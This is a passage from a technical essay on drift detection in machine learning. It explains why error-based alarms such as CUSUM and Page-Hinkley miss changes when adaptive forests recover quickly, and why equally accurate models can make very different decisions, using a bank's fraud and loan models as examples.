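A detector that missed the transient can still raise an alarm later. Once the error rate is back to normal, the CUSUM falls by 0.01 per case on average, but each error raises it, and eventually a chance cluster of errors will push it over any finite threshold. The average wait grows exponentially with the threshold, so a high threshold makes such alarms rare, but it doesn't make them more informative.

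Minato and colleagues call these alarms entirely uninformative about when the change came, which is perhaps slightly too strong for the period just after the recovery. In the worked example, the sum peaks at 10 and takes around 1,000 cases to fall back to zero, and an alarm is somewhat more likely than usual during that time. But a chance cluster still determines when the alarm sounds, which could be 200 cases after the change or 900. Once the sum has returned to zero, the timing of an alarm is unrelated to the change.

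An investigator would normally look for the cause shortly before the alarm. With a CUSUM, the usual estimate of when a change began is the last case at which the sum was zero. Suppose the thieves changed their method in March, the model recovered within a day, and the alarm sounded in May. The last zero is then probably in April or May, so the staff would search the wrong weeks. Minato and colleagues use "late alarm" for one that sounds after the forest has replaced its first tree but while the error is still high. Unlike the alarm in May, a late alarm does detect the change.

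### Forecast recovery in quality control

Quality engineers met the same problem in the 1990s. Ordinary control charts assume that successive measurements are independent, but readings taken every minute from a chemical process are correlated. In 1988, Alwan and Roberts had proposed fitting a time-series model, using it to forecast each measurement from the earlier ones, and charting the forecast errors. If the model is right, the errors are independent as long as the process is undisturbed, so the standard charts can be used on them.

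The difficulty appears when the process shifts. As Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, explain, the forecasts adjust to the new level, and the forecast errors shrink with them. For a common family of models, a lasting shift of size c produces an expected error, k periods later, of

c · [ (1 − φ) + (φ − θ)θᵏ ] / (1 − θ)

Here φ is how much of one measurement carries over into the next, and θ is how much of the last forecast error is left out when the forecast is updated. With φ = 1 the formula reduces to cθᵏ, the case of a running average with a learning rate of 1 − θ. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, uses θ = 0.9 as a typical case, in which the error almost disappears after 50 periods. Tang says the engineer has a "limited window" for catching the shift.

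With θ = 0, the error falls to (1 − φ)c after one period and stays there. If φ is 0.95, a shift of 1 produces one error of 1.00 and then a steady error of 0.05. The forecasting model's coefficients never change in this example. The forecast adapts because it starts from the latest measurement, which already contains the shift.

Dyer and colleagues simulated how long three kinds of chart take to signal such a shift. They set every chart to give a false alarm once in 300 periods on average, and ran each combination 10,000 times with a shift of one standard deviation of the noise. When φ was 0.95, the individuals chart, which signals when a single error is too large, took 290 periods on average, compared with 300 when there is no shift. A chart that uses a running average of the errors instead took 194. On another process, whose errors kept about 95 percent of the shift, the same two charts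 took 42 and 9 periods. The shift was the same size in both cases, so the difference came from how far the forecast recovered.

Their simulations also include forecasts that overcorrect. With φ = 0.95 and θ = −0.9, the expected errors after the shift are 1.00, −0.85, 0.82, −0.68 and so on. A chart that adds or averages them loses much of the evidence because positive and negative errors cancel. A classifier's errors are zeros and ones, so they cannot cancel this way, but its error rate could temporarily fall below normal and offset part of an earlier rise.

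In a factory, a forecast can be accurate while the product is wrong. If a machine slips and every bolt comes out a tenth of a millimetre too wide, a forecast that has adapted predicts the wide bolts accurately. The engineer still wants to stop the machine, because the customer ordered a particular width. Someone who accepted the practical argument for trusting the error rate would tell the engineer to ignore the shift once the forecast had caught up. The engineer can reject that advice because the specified width doesn't depend on the forecast, but a bank that has only its training labels has no comparable standard.

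### The engineers' remedies

Some remedies are meant to make better use of the short window. Dyer and colleagues credit several studies from 1994, among them Superville and Adams (1994), *An evaluation of forecast-based quality control schemes*, with drawing attention to how forecast recovery affects average delays. Later work also judged charts by the probability of a signal in the first few periods. An average can mislead here because a chart may either signal at the first large error or go hundreds of periods before signaling by chance.

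In 1996, Lin and Adams proposed combining two charts. A limit on single errors detects a large shift immediately, and a running average of the errors detects any small error that remains. In the simulations with φ = 0.95, the combined chart took 242 periods to detect the shift, longer than the running average alone, but Dyer and colleagues recommend it as a compromise across many kinds of process. Dyer and colleagues also introduced their own chart in *The Reverse Moving Average Control Chart for Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, because the changing pattern of errors makes it hard to choose among the standard charts.

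Other remedies change how a chart accumulates evidence. Shu, Jiang and Tsui developed a weighted CUSUM in 2008 that counts some errors more than others. Tang combined a one-sided running average with a head start, so the chart starts partway to its limit. In Tang's calculations, this chart did at least as well as the weighted CUSUM and better than the ordinary CUSUM. However, a head start mainly helps with shifts that are present when monitoring begins, because its effect wears off in normal operation.

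These methods all need some evidence to remain in the errors, and the one that relies on a single large error does not work for a classifier. A single forecast error can be remarkable for its size, such as five standard deviations, but a wrong decision on a payment always counts as 1, whether or not the world has changed. The bank therefore needs several errors close together before it can conclude anything.

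Another approach is to chart the raw measurements, which keep the full shift, instead of the errors. According to *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* (2002), such a chart can be effective, but its success depends on how the inertia of the process relates to the size of the disturbance. In *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, Wardell, Moskowitz and Plante (1992) explored putting control limits on the forecasts themselves. This idea follows from the arithmetic of the running average, where the error returns to zero while the estimate moves by the whole of d. In the dissertation *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, Wardell took up the same idea in the hope of earlier warnings, and found that no single chart was best in all cases.

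The bank's equivalent of a chart of forecasts would be a chart of the live model's decisions, such as the share of payments it blocks each day. That chart would reveal a change in criteria that made the model stricter or more lenient overall. But if the model stopped blocking night-time electronics purchases and blocked an equal number of petrol-station purchases instead, the daily share would stay the same.

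## How often the evidence is lost in experiments

Most of the direct evidence on whether a model adapts to a change before a detector catches it comes from Minato and colleagues. They ran adaptive random forests on streams and recorded when the forest replaced a tree and when an alarm outside the forest sounded. The alarms caught anywhere from none of the changes to nearly all of them, depending on the detector, the size of the change and a few settings that most users would leave alone.

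### A boundary that jumps

In the simplest streams, every case has two attributes, x₀ and x₁, which follow standard normal distributions. The label is positive if x₀ + x₁ is above 0. At the moment of change this limit jumps to a higher value b, so a model that stopped learning would get every case between 0 and b wrong. The error jump is therefore

Δe = Φ(b/√2) − 0.5

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With b = 1 the jump is 0.26, and with b = 4 it is almost 0.50.

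Minato and colleagues calculated the jump from this formula because they could not measure it from the forest's errors. With b = 4, the average error over a window after the change suggested a jump of only about 0.02, because the forest recovered within that window. A chart of average error at the bank would have shown a rise of 2 percentage points, compared with 50 for a frozen model.

The alarm outside the forest was a CUSUM with a tolerance of 0.01. With a threshold of 50, it detected fewer than 1 percent of changes of any size. With a threshold of 25, it detected 92 percent of changes with a jump near 0.33, but only 4 percent of those at 0.50 and none of those below 0.11. On a frozen model, it would have detected the largest change most easily, after about 50 cases.

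Even the successful alarms were mostly late. In one set of runs with a threshold of 25, the alarm sounded in more than 95 percent of runs, but in 88 percent the forest had already replaced a tree. A late alarm is still useful to a fraud team that wants to know about a new method of theft.

The experiment's design may partly explain the results for the largest jumps. Half of the labels are positive before the change, and a share of 0.5 − Δe is positive afterwards. The positive share therefore falls to 17 percent at a jump of 0.33 and to almost zero at 0.50, where the forest can recover by answering "negative" to everything. Fraud does not usually become so easy to classify when thieves change their method. The streams do not include a change that swaps the two labels, which would have raised the error even more and made the new rule as hard to learn as the old one.

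A second test with the same kind of shift gave better results for moderate changes. The outside alarm was a Page-Hinkley test with a threshold of 25, and an alarm counted as a detection if it came within 1,000 cases of the change. For jumps between 0.09 and 0.25, the alarm missed no changes on the forest, a better result than on a single Hoeffding tree. The forest also caused about half as many false alarms before the change, because ten voting trees make steadier errors than one. Misses became more common above 0.25 and reached 100 percent at 0.50.

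SEA, a standard test stream, has three attributes between 0 and 10, and the label depends on whether the first two add up to more than a limit θ. When θ changes, the share of labels that change is the difference between the squares of the old and new limits, divided by 200. The usual sequence of limits is 8, 9, 7 and 9.5, which gives shares of 0.085, 0.16 and 0.21. All three are below the level at which the Page-Hinkley test began to miss changes, which may explain why researchers did not notice the problem earlier.

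### Which part of the forest removes the errors

Minato and colleagues separated the effects of leaf updates and tree replacement by replaying each stream from the moment of change, starting with the same forest each time. In the first version, the forest stayed frozen. In the second, its trees kept learning but none could be replaced. In the third, the forest could replace one tree, and in the fourth it adapted as usual. The difference in excess errors between one version and the next shows how much each mechanism contributes.

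Learning within the existing trees accounted for 98.6 percent of the errors that adaptation removed. The first replacement accounted for 0.71 percent and all later ones for 0.56 percent. These shares depend on the order in which the mechanisms take effect, so a different order could increase the share due to replacement.

Replacing trees still made the alarm much less likely to detect a change. With an error jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 50, the CUSUM detected 0 of 100 changes when the forest adapted fully, 18 when it could replace only one tree, and 49 when it could replace none.

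A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. A frozen forest keeps making extra errors, so a jump of 0.33 produces about 1,300 of them over 4,000 cases. Of these, 0.71 percent is about 9 errors and 0.56 percent is about 7. Those 16 errors hardly affect accuracy. But the CUSUM's peak on the fully adapting forest averages about 33 for slightly smaller jumps, and another 16 errors would bring it close to the threshold of 50, so we would expect a detection rate of about half.

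The trees were still learning in the runs with 49 detections, so blocking replacement is not enough to make such an alarm reliable. This also counts against a design in which the outside alarm controls when the forest may replace a tree. Minato and colleagues suggest that such a system would also have to slow down or postpone the leaf updates, but they have not tested this.

The first tree replacement is a good early sign of recovery. For jumps above 0.15, its timing correlated well with when the excess error had halved (a rank correlation of 0.73 for medium jumps and 0.78 for large ones). It had almost no relation to when the model fully recovered. The bank could in principle treat replacements as an alarm, but the forest also replaces trees when nothing has changed.

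A forest starts to adapt early because it has ten internal detectors and needs only one of them to fire. If the detectors' delays were independent and memoryless, the first of the ten would fire ten times sooner on average than a single detector. The trees learn from the same stream, so their delays are not independent. Even so, compared with a single tree that can also replace parts of itself, the forest's average time to its first replacement was at least 4 times shorter at a jump of 0.14 and 8 times shorter at 0.33.

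### Simulated financial markets

The most lopsided results come from ProteuS, a generator of artificial financial series that imitates four exchange-traded funds. Minato and colleagues generated 1,080 streams by combining 12 transitions from one market regime to another, three levels of volatility clustering and 30 random seeds. Each stream had 8,000 cases and one transition, which began to show halfway through and took 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. The models received the latest return and the volatility over the past 20 periods.

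The Page-Hinkley test, now with a threshold of 15, detected 932 of the 1,080 changes when it monitored a plain Hoeffding tree and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. EDDM detected 882 with the tree and none with the forest. Page-Hinkley also detected no changes when it monitored Streaming Random Patches, another adaptive ensemble. The 1,080 streams are not independent trials, but monitoring the tree led to more detections in all 30 seeds.

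DDM is missing from this comparison because its default settings gave too many false alarms on both models. The claim that it is affected in the same way therefore rests on the mathematics.

ADWIN found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes on the same adaptive forest, so the forest's errors still contained enough evidence for a detector that did not need to accumulate it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes found, and 1 is a perfect score. The ranges cover the three levels of volatility clustering.

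| Detector | Plain tree | Forest, internal checks after every case | Forest, internal checks every 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | 0.75–0.98 | 0.00 | 0.56–0.68 |
| EDDM | 0.68–0.94 | 0.00 | not tested |
| ADWIN | 0.80–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 |
| KSWIN | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

KSWIN is another windowed detector. It uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of recent errors with that of older ones. The test measures the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

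The plain tree also learns from every case, yet Page-Hinkley still caught most of the changes. So continued learning alone does not make a cumulative detector useless, unless the model recovers within the few dozen cases that the detector needs. The 2012 experiment by Gama and colleagues, which also used incremental trees, fits this pattern.

The zeros in the table also depend on how often the model's internal detectors run their test. When the forest's detectors ran it every 32 cases instead of after every case, replacements came later and Page-Hinkley recovered a good part of its performance. With Streaming Random Patches, the same change raised its F1 score only to between 0.07 and 0.10.

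Average delays would not have revealed this failure. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that its measure of delay covers only the changes a detector has found. On Streaming Random Patches with checks every 32 cases, Page-Hinkley missed nearly all the changes, yet its average delay was 17 to 21 cases, slightly shorter than on the plain tree.

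The windowed detectors had easy conditions in this test because the models made no errors before the change. A few errors therefore stood out, and ADWIN needed only 9 cases on average. The detectors also had different false alarm rates. To equalise them, Minato and colleagues would have had to make ADWIN 45 times more conservative relative to CUSUM. On artificial error sequences, which had a normal error rate above zero and no model recovering in the background, CUSUM, the cumulative detector, did best. It detected 93 percent of the changes, compared with 89 percent for ADWIN and 71 percent for KSWIN, which raised 8 or 9 false alarms per thousand cases before the change.

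### Detectors that check at different intervals

ADWIN can also miss changes on an adaptive forest because of how often it runs its test. The version in River, the Python library that Minato and colleagues used, tests only once every 32 cases by default, to save computing time. The *ADWINConfig* settings page for Frouros, another Python library, gives the same default. Up to 31 cases may therefore pass after a change before ADWIN tests the new errors. The average delay in detecting a large change is about 23 cases, and most of that is the wait for the next test.

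Suppose the bank's outside ADWIN checks every 32 payments while the ADWINs inside the forest check after each one. The forest can then replace trees and recover before the outside ADWIN next checks. In experiments with these intervals, the outside ADWIN missed more than half of the changes with jumps above 0.35, and it missed a larger share as the jumps grew. When both checked after every case, it missed fewer than 5 percent of changes with jumps above 0.30. It also usually fired before the forest replaced a tree, because the votes of ten trees give a steadier error rate than any one tree. On a single adaptive tree, the outside ADWIN missed about 40 percent of the changes even when both checked after every case.

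This failure looks the same as CUSUM's, since in both cases larger changes are harder to detect. But the bank can fix it by changing one number. Making CUSUM check more often would not help, because it already updates after every case.

It is unclear how common the unfavourable combination is in practice. Minato and colleagues describe it as River's default. In scikit-multiflow, an older library, the forest's built-in detector is by default an ordinary ADWIN with its own confidence setting. If that detector also checks every 32 cases, the forest would resemble the last column of the table, where Page-Hinkley found many of the changes.

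### Lower thresholds and false alarms

Lowering a cumulative detector's threshold helps when a stream had almost no errors before the change. This was true of the boundary streams, where the CUSUM with a threshold of 8 reliably detected jumps above 0.15, including the largest. On noisier data, a threshold that low causes far too many false alarms.

Minato and colleagues simulated changes of many sizes and recorded how high the CUSUM rose after each. They looked for a threshold that 95 percent of the peaks would exceed and that would keep false alarms within their limit. A threshold of about 22 meets both requirements for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40, but no threshold does for jumps below 0.12. When the range extended to 0.50, the forest recovered so quickly that the calibration failed in 63 percent of 10,000 resamplings. A bank could use this method with simulated fraud if it can guess how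 large the next change will be.

An adaptive forest can also cause false alarms. With checks after every case, one of its internal detectors fires by chance about once in 170 cases on an unchanged stream. The forest then replaces a working tree with one that has seen little data. The new tree makes more errors for a while, and this burst of errors may set off an outside alarm even though the world has not changed. When the normal error rate is near zero, the bursts are small and the other trees compensate for them. On noisy data, the bursts are larger and more frequent.

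Minato and colleagues give this explanation for their results on INSECTS, a benchmark built from insect-sensor recordings. On the stream with one gradual change, Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms when it monitored the plain tree and 86 when it monitored the adaptive forest. Only one alarm counted as correct in each case, or 14 percent of the alarms for the tree and about 1 percent for the forest. The normal error rate on the INSECTS streams was between 16 and 26 percent.

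Not every extra alarm among the 86 is necessarily false. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) recommends counting further alarms within the detection window of the same change as repeated alarms, since a detector that fires several times for one change would otherwise look worse than it is. A gradual change leaves plenty of time for repeats. It can also cause false alarms: *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) found this for error-based detectors when a change was spread over a long stretch. Neither point explains why the forest had twelve times as many alarms as the tree on the same data. But the comparison uses one stream with one change, and the plain tree gives the same output every time, so the difference cannot be tested for significance.

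ADWIN had the same problem. On this stream, F1 was 0.06 for ADWIN on the forest, 0.02 for Page-Hinkley on the forest and 0.25 for Page-Hinkley on the tree. On a second INSECTS stream with large changes, the scores were 0.16, 0.19 and 0.31, in the same order. The near-perfect results from the simulated markets did not carry over to noisy sensor data.

We can learn little from the other real streams. On a third INSECTS stream, two of the five changes would raise the error, by 0.68 and 0.24, and the other three would lower it. Page-Hinkley did badly on both models there. Three versions of a benchmark on bank account fraud, the closest match to the bank in our example, had error jumps of about zero, so no alarm on the error rate could have found much in them, whether or not the model was learning.

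### Other tests with a model in the loop

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments yet, and older comparisons of detectors are a poor substitute. According to Minato and colleagues, the standard comparisons either feed the detector a ready-made sequence of errors or use streams with no adapting classifier. A 2018 study by Stirling and colleagues compared detectors inside adaptive trees but measured only accuracy.

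Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a detector works. Bifet's *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* showed that even a "detector" that does not detect change at all can improve accuracy. Khan and Sadaoui's comparison of 15 methods has the same limitation. Their adaptive forest scored equally well on abrupt and gradual synthetic changes, averaging 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while Hoeffding trees that retrained after an alarm scored around 0.6. The forest therefore copes with gradual change, at least on clean data, but Khan and Sadaoui did not attach an outside alarm to it and count the changes the alarm missed.

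Recent studies that measure the alarms tend to keep the model fixed between alarms. Komorniczak's *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) compared eight measures of detection quality with accuracy, using five types of classifier. Each classifier learned from the first batch of 200 cases and then stayed the same until a randomly generated alarm triggered a rebuild. This is a sensible way to study the measures, but the model cannot recover before the alarm.

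The tests on neural networks have the same gap. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025), the detector receives a network's error rate on each batch. In one design, the system retrains the final layers of five networks after an alarm.

The server-load study *AdaptLSTM* comes closer to a useful test. Over 301 time steps and under four kinds of drift, ADWIN and DDM never raised an alarm and Page-Hinkley raised one. The network they monitored learned only after an alarm, so without alarms it stayed frozen and its errors stayed high. The detectors missed the drift because they were unsuited to forecasting errors, so the result doesn't support the blind spot. The study also includes a network that learned at every step and recovered much of its accuracy, but none of the classical detectors monitored it. Such a test would be easy to run, and Minato and colleagues list neural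 networks among the things they have yet to try. The behavior of the running average suggests that a network with a high learning rate would erase its errors in much the same way, but whether it would do so fast enough is unknown.

### How far the results carry

All of these experiments assume immediate labels. The bank's labels arrive late, which makes the alarm more likely to sound before the model adapts. If every label comes 200 payments late, the model makes 200 decisions after the change before it can learn anything about the new tactic. At an error jump of 0.30, those decisions contain 60 extra errors, more than enough to push a CUSUM past a threshold of 25. The alarm would still be late, but a forest could not prevent it by learning quickly.

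Gower-Winter and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the adaptive forest depends on prompt labels. When they updated it only every 50 cases on the electricity data, its accuracy fell from 88.3 to 81.1 percent. When they updated it only every 5,000 cases on the forest cover data, its accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.7 percent. The error rate is therefore most likely to hide a change where labels arrive almost at once, as they do when a system predicts the next price or click.

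Gower-Winter and colleagues also object, more basically, that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector compares two stretches of data, and the result depends on where one stretch ends and the other begins. Their example is a quantity whose average climbs steadily. If the detector cuts the record in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about half as much as the values at the two ends. If it cuts near one end, the averages describe that end well and the other badly. An alarm shows that two stretches differ, but the choice of stretches may have produced much of the difference. In practice nobody knows when the real changes happened, so researchers can rarely check whether an alarm was right.

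This objection is weak for the boundary streams, where the change happens at one known case, so it is clear when a detector missed it. It matters more for the gradual INSECTS stream, where the "moment of change" is partly a convention and a different convention could turn some false alarms into correct ones. The artificial data make the experiments less realistic, but without them we could not reliably count missed changes.

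The new labels in the synthetic streams were correct by construction, and the forest's accuracy was about 98.5 percent even after the largest shift. One could therefore argue that the forest was right to follow every change and that a missed alarm did no harm. But the CUSUM received only zeros and ones. If somebody had produced the same sequence of labels by mistake or on purpose, the forest would have learned it just as quickly, and the alarm would have missed the change just as often.

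## Why a low error rate does not identify the decision rule

Better settings would have caught some of the changes the alarms missed in these experiments. But even a detector that caught every rise in the error rate would only measure how often the model is wrong. Two very different rules can be wrong equally often, so the bank's model can reverse many of its decisions and end up with the same error rate.

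### Two rules with the same error

Suppose the bank runs February's rule and April's rule on the same payments and checks both against the same labels. Where the rules agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those payments add equally to both error rates. Because each rule can only pass or block a payment, exactly one is right where they differ. The error rates are therefore equal exactly when each rule is right on half of the payments where they differ.

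The same reasoning limits how much the rules can differ. Let a be the share of payments on which only the old rule is right, b the share on which only the new rule is right, and c the share on which both are wrong. The old rule's error is e₁ = b + c and the new rule's is e₂ = a + c. The rules differ on a share D = a + b of the payments, so

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

Since c cannot be negative, D is at most e₁ + e₂. It is also at least the difference between the two error rates. If both rules have an error rate of 5 percent, they can differ on anything from 0 to 10 percent of payments, reaching 10 percent if they never make the same mistake. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) proves the same upper bound and gives the example of two models that are right in 90 and 91 percent of cases, which can differ on anything from 1 to 19 percent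 of them.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, construct a dataset on which the best rules differ as much as the bound allows. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no attributes, and a case is positive if it has exactly one of them. No linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of the attributes with a limit, can get every case right. Four linear rules tie for best, and each gets a different 25 cases wrong. Any two therefore differ on 50 cases, and the four never all agree on a case.

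Loan decisions provide a less artificial example. Suppose that one group makes up 8 percent of a bank's applicants and that half of its members would repay. The old rule refuses all of them and the new rule accepts all of them. On everyone else the two rules agree, and their mistakes there amount to 1 percent of all applications. The old rule wrongly refuses the group's good payers, who are 4 percent of all applicants. The new rule wrongly accepts its bad payers, who are also 4 percent. Both rules have an overall error of 5 percent, yet every member of the group gets a different decision. (This assumes that the bank can find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which lenders often cannot.)

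A few more good payers could cause such a switch in a decision-tree leaf that contains only this group and has received almost equal numbers of good and bad payers.

### When the labels change as well

The limit of 10 percent holds only if both rules face the same labels. Suppose instead that a share r of the labels flips while the mix of payments stays the same. Let e₁ be the old rule's error on the old labels and e₂ the new rule's error on the new ones. If neither rule made any mistakes, they would differ on exactly the payments whose labels flipped. A mistake by either rule can add or remove one difference, so

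r − e₁ − e₂ ≤ D ≤ r + e₁ + e₂

A new filing policy could flip the labels on 300 of 1,000 payments. If the old and new rules each make 50 mistakes across the 1,000 payments, the error rate is 5 percent both before and after the change.

- The rules differ least if all 100 mistakes fall on different flipped payments. The old rule had already given 50 of them the decision that later became correct, and the new rule still gives another 50 the old decision. That leaves 200 changed decisions.
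- They differ most if all 100 mistakes fall on different payments whose labels did not flip. The model then changes its decision on those 100 payments as well as on the 300, which makes 400.

The rule has therefore changed on 20 to 40 percent of payments. If no labels had been flipped, the same two error rates would be consistent with a change on 0 to 10 percent. The bank would need to know r to distinguish these cases, and it cannot work out r from the two error rates.

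A sudden flip of 300 labels in every 1,000 would temporarily raise the error rate, and a perfect detector would catch the rise. But once the error rate had returned to 5 percent, the bank could not tell from it whether the model had adopted a new rule or the labels had briefly changed and then changed back. If the investigators introduced their policy for one merchant at a time, the error rate might never rise enough to be distinguishable from random variation.

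### When the labels change but the error does not

The equal-error condition also applies to one fixed rule and two sets of labels. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that drift can leave a fixed classifier's error unchanged when the distribution of inputs stays the same. The proof shows that this happens if the gains and losses on the cases whose labels changed cancel out. With two possible labels, each flip makes a right decision wrong or a wrong one right, so the gains and losses cancel when the model was right on half of the flipped cases. For a model with an error of 5 percent, up to 10 percent of the labels can flip in this way.

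A live model can keep learning from new labels without lowering its error, because it may be too simple for the drift to show. Hinder and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for any class of rules with limited flexibility, the labels can change while both the best rule in the class and its error stay the same.

The proof works by counting possibilities, as a small example shows. If nine payments all have different amounts and the only rules allowed are of the form "block everything above this limit", there are ten possible rules. Each can make between zero and nine mistakes, so there are at most 100 combinations of a best rule and its number of mistakes. But there are 512 ways to label the nine payments "block" or "allow", so some different labelings must share both the best rule and its number of mistakes. If the labels changed from one such labeling to another, a model that had already found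 the best rule would still have the best rule, and its error rate would stay the same.

### A detector that uses the model's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each label before they decide. Lu and colleagues use these probabilities to build a detector that is meant to catch drift before the error rate moves. Their prediction uncertainty index is

u = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the true label)

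Suppose the model gives a legitimate payment a 10 percent chance of being fraud, so the index is 0.10. If it later gives a similar payment a 40 percent chance, the index is 0.40, but the model still passes the payment and makes no error.

The detector collects these values in batches and tries every split of the recent batches into an older and a newer part. For each split, it sorts the correctly classified cases into bins by their index and puts all the mistakes into one extra bin. It then uses a chi-squared test to check whether the proportions in the bins differ between the two parts. The detector raises an alarm if any split gives a p-value below a threshold. It doesn't correct for testing many splits, so the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than the threshold.

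Lu and colleagues prove that if two stretches have identical histograms of the index, with mistakes and correct decisions in separate bins, they also have the same error rate. They also give an example of two stretches that have the same error rate, 50 percent, but different histograms. In one stretch, half of the cases have an index below 0.1 and the other half above 0.9. In the other, the values lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9. The index therefore contains strictly more information than the error rate.

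Lu and colleagues compared the new detector with seven others, including DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley, on eight datasets with three types of classifier. The new detector gave the highest accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations when the classifiers kept learning, and in 15 when they learned only at the start and after an alarm. A win by any of its three threshold settings counted, so it had three chances in each comparison. Some of the margins were small. With a neural network that kept learning, its best setting reached 98.2 percent on one version of the SEA stream, compared with 97.9 percent for the best rival.

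The experiments measured accuracy after adaptation, not how many changes the detector missed, how late it detected others or how often it raised false alarms. Better accuracy is weak evidence that the alarms are right, as the earlier comparisons of detectors showed. The index also needs the true label of each case, so late labels delay it as much as they delay an alarm based on errors.

The index cannot identify the rule either. In the loan example, suppose the old model gives every member of the group a 90 percent chance of defaulting, and the new one gives every member a 90 percent chance of repaying. Under the old model, the good payers have an index of 0.9 and the bad payers 0.1. Under the new model, these values are swapped. Since the group has equal numbers of both, the histogram is the same before and after, although the model has reversed its decision on every member. A confidence-based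 detector is most useful when the model's confidence changes, but a model can apply a new rule with the same confidence as the old one.

### How much equally accurate models differ in practice

These examples show that equally accurate models can differ, and there is a good deal of research on how often they do. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best. Marx and colleagues use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where such models make conflicting decisions about individuals cases. The related term *underspecification* describes a training procedure that can return many different models with equally good test results.

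Marx and colleagues measure predictive multiplicity in two ways. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that could change by switching from the best model to a single competitor. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with the best model. Ambiguity is at least as high as discrepancy because it counts the disagreements of all competitors, which can fall on different cases.

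They computed both for linear rules on eight datasets about reoffending and related outcomes in the United States, using a program that searched for the competing rules whose decisions differed most. On one dataset, where the best rule had an error of about 33 percent, a rule that was at most 1 percentage point less accurate changed 17 percent of the decisions. Ambiguity was 44 percent on that dataset and ranged from 4 to 53 percent across all eight.

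A live model doesn't search for the most different rule, so these figures probably overstate how much its rule would change. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions to the same data, they found a discrepancy of 7 percent and an ambiguity of 10 percent.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared models before and after an update, which is closer to the bank's situation. They trained one neural network on a random half of a dataset and another on all of it. On fresh cases, the two networks' decisions differed 5.8 percent of the time for income data, 5.0 percent for credit data and 4.2 percent for home loans. When the update added only 5 percent of the data, the shares were 2.8, 2.9 and 0.7 percent. In every comparison, the networks were about equally good at ranking positive cases above negative ones. The researchers drew the smaller training sets at random,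 so these decisions changed without any drift in the data.

The bank could partly predict which decisions an update would change. In the small updates, 73 to 85 percent of the changed decisions were in cases where equally good versions of the earlier network already disagreed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, a 2026 paper, suggests that this kind of check need not take much computation. In one test, a small set of models gave nearly the same estimate of ambiguity as a set of roughly two million, as long as the small set varied both the training data and the models' settings.

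Randomness in training can also make a large difference. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50 percent among models with similar accuracy. But ambiguity is the share of cases on which any two models in the set disagree, so two models picked at random would usually disagree on far fewer cases.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) provides the best evidence that multiplicity can be mild. Singh and Castillo studied data from Catalan prisons, where a statistical tool has helped assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy on the training data and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91 percent of the people, and all 78 agreed on nearly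 70 percent.

Singh and Castillo also showed that in a large set of models with an average error of e, the average pair can disagree on at most about 2e(1 − e) of cases. Scoring systems of this kind had an error of roughly 35 percent on the test data, which gives a maximum of about 46 percent. The observed disagreement was only 9 percent because the systems mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave very different weights to the same attributes. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

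This finding weakens the argument when a stream's labels have not changed. If the bank's labels mean what they did in February and the error rate is steady, the model's decisions have probably changed mainly on borderline cases. Those cases can still matter, since the loan applicants in the example, half of whom would repay, are also borderline. The finding does not carry over to changed labels, because all 78 systems learned from labels that followed the same legal rules, whereas a live model may learn from labels that follow a new policy.

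Combining models does not solve this problem either. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, found that a group of equally accurate models identified doubtful cases for human review better than a single model did, but warned that models may agree and all be wrong. The trees in an adaptive forest all learn from the same labels, so if the labels change, the trees are likely to change together.

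### Measuring the error by group or by class

One might object that the overall error rate is too crude, and that the bank could measure error separately for each group of customers or for each true label (class). For loans, the errors by class are the share of good payers the bank refuses and the share of bad payers it accepts.

These measures catch some changes that the overall rate misses. If a model becomes more accurate for one group and less accurate for another, the error by group will show it. Small groups are also worth watching closely. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that the predictions of equally good models vary most near the decision boundary, and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. On one dataset that Marx and colleagues used, ambiguity was 72.9 percent for African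 Americans and 37.2 percent for white people.

But in the loan example, the error by group does not reveal the change. The group's error is 50 percent under both the old rule, which refuses everyone in the group, and the new one, which accepts them all. The error by class does reveal it, because wrongful refusals fall by 4 percent of all applications and wrongful acceptances rise by the same amount.

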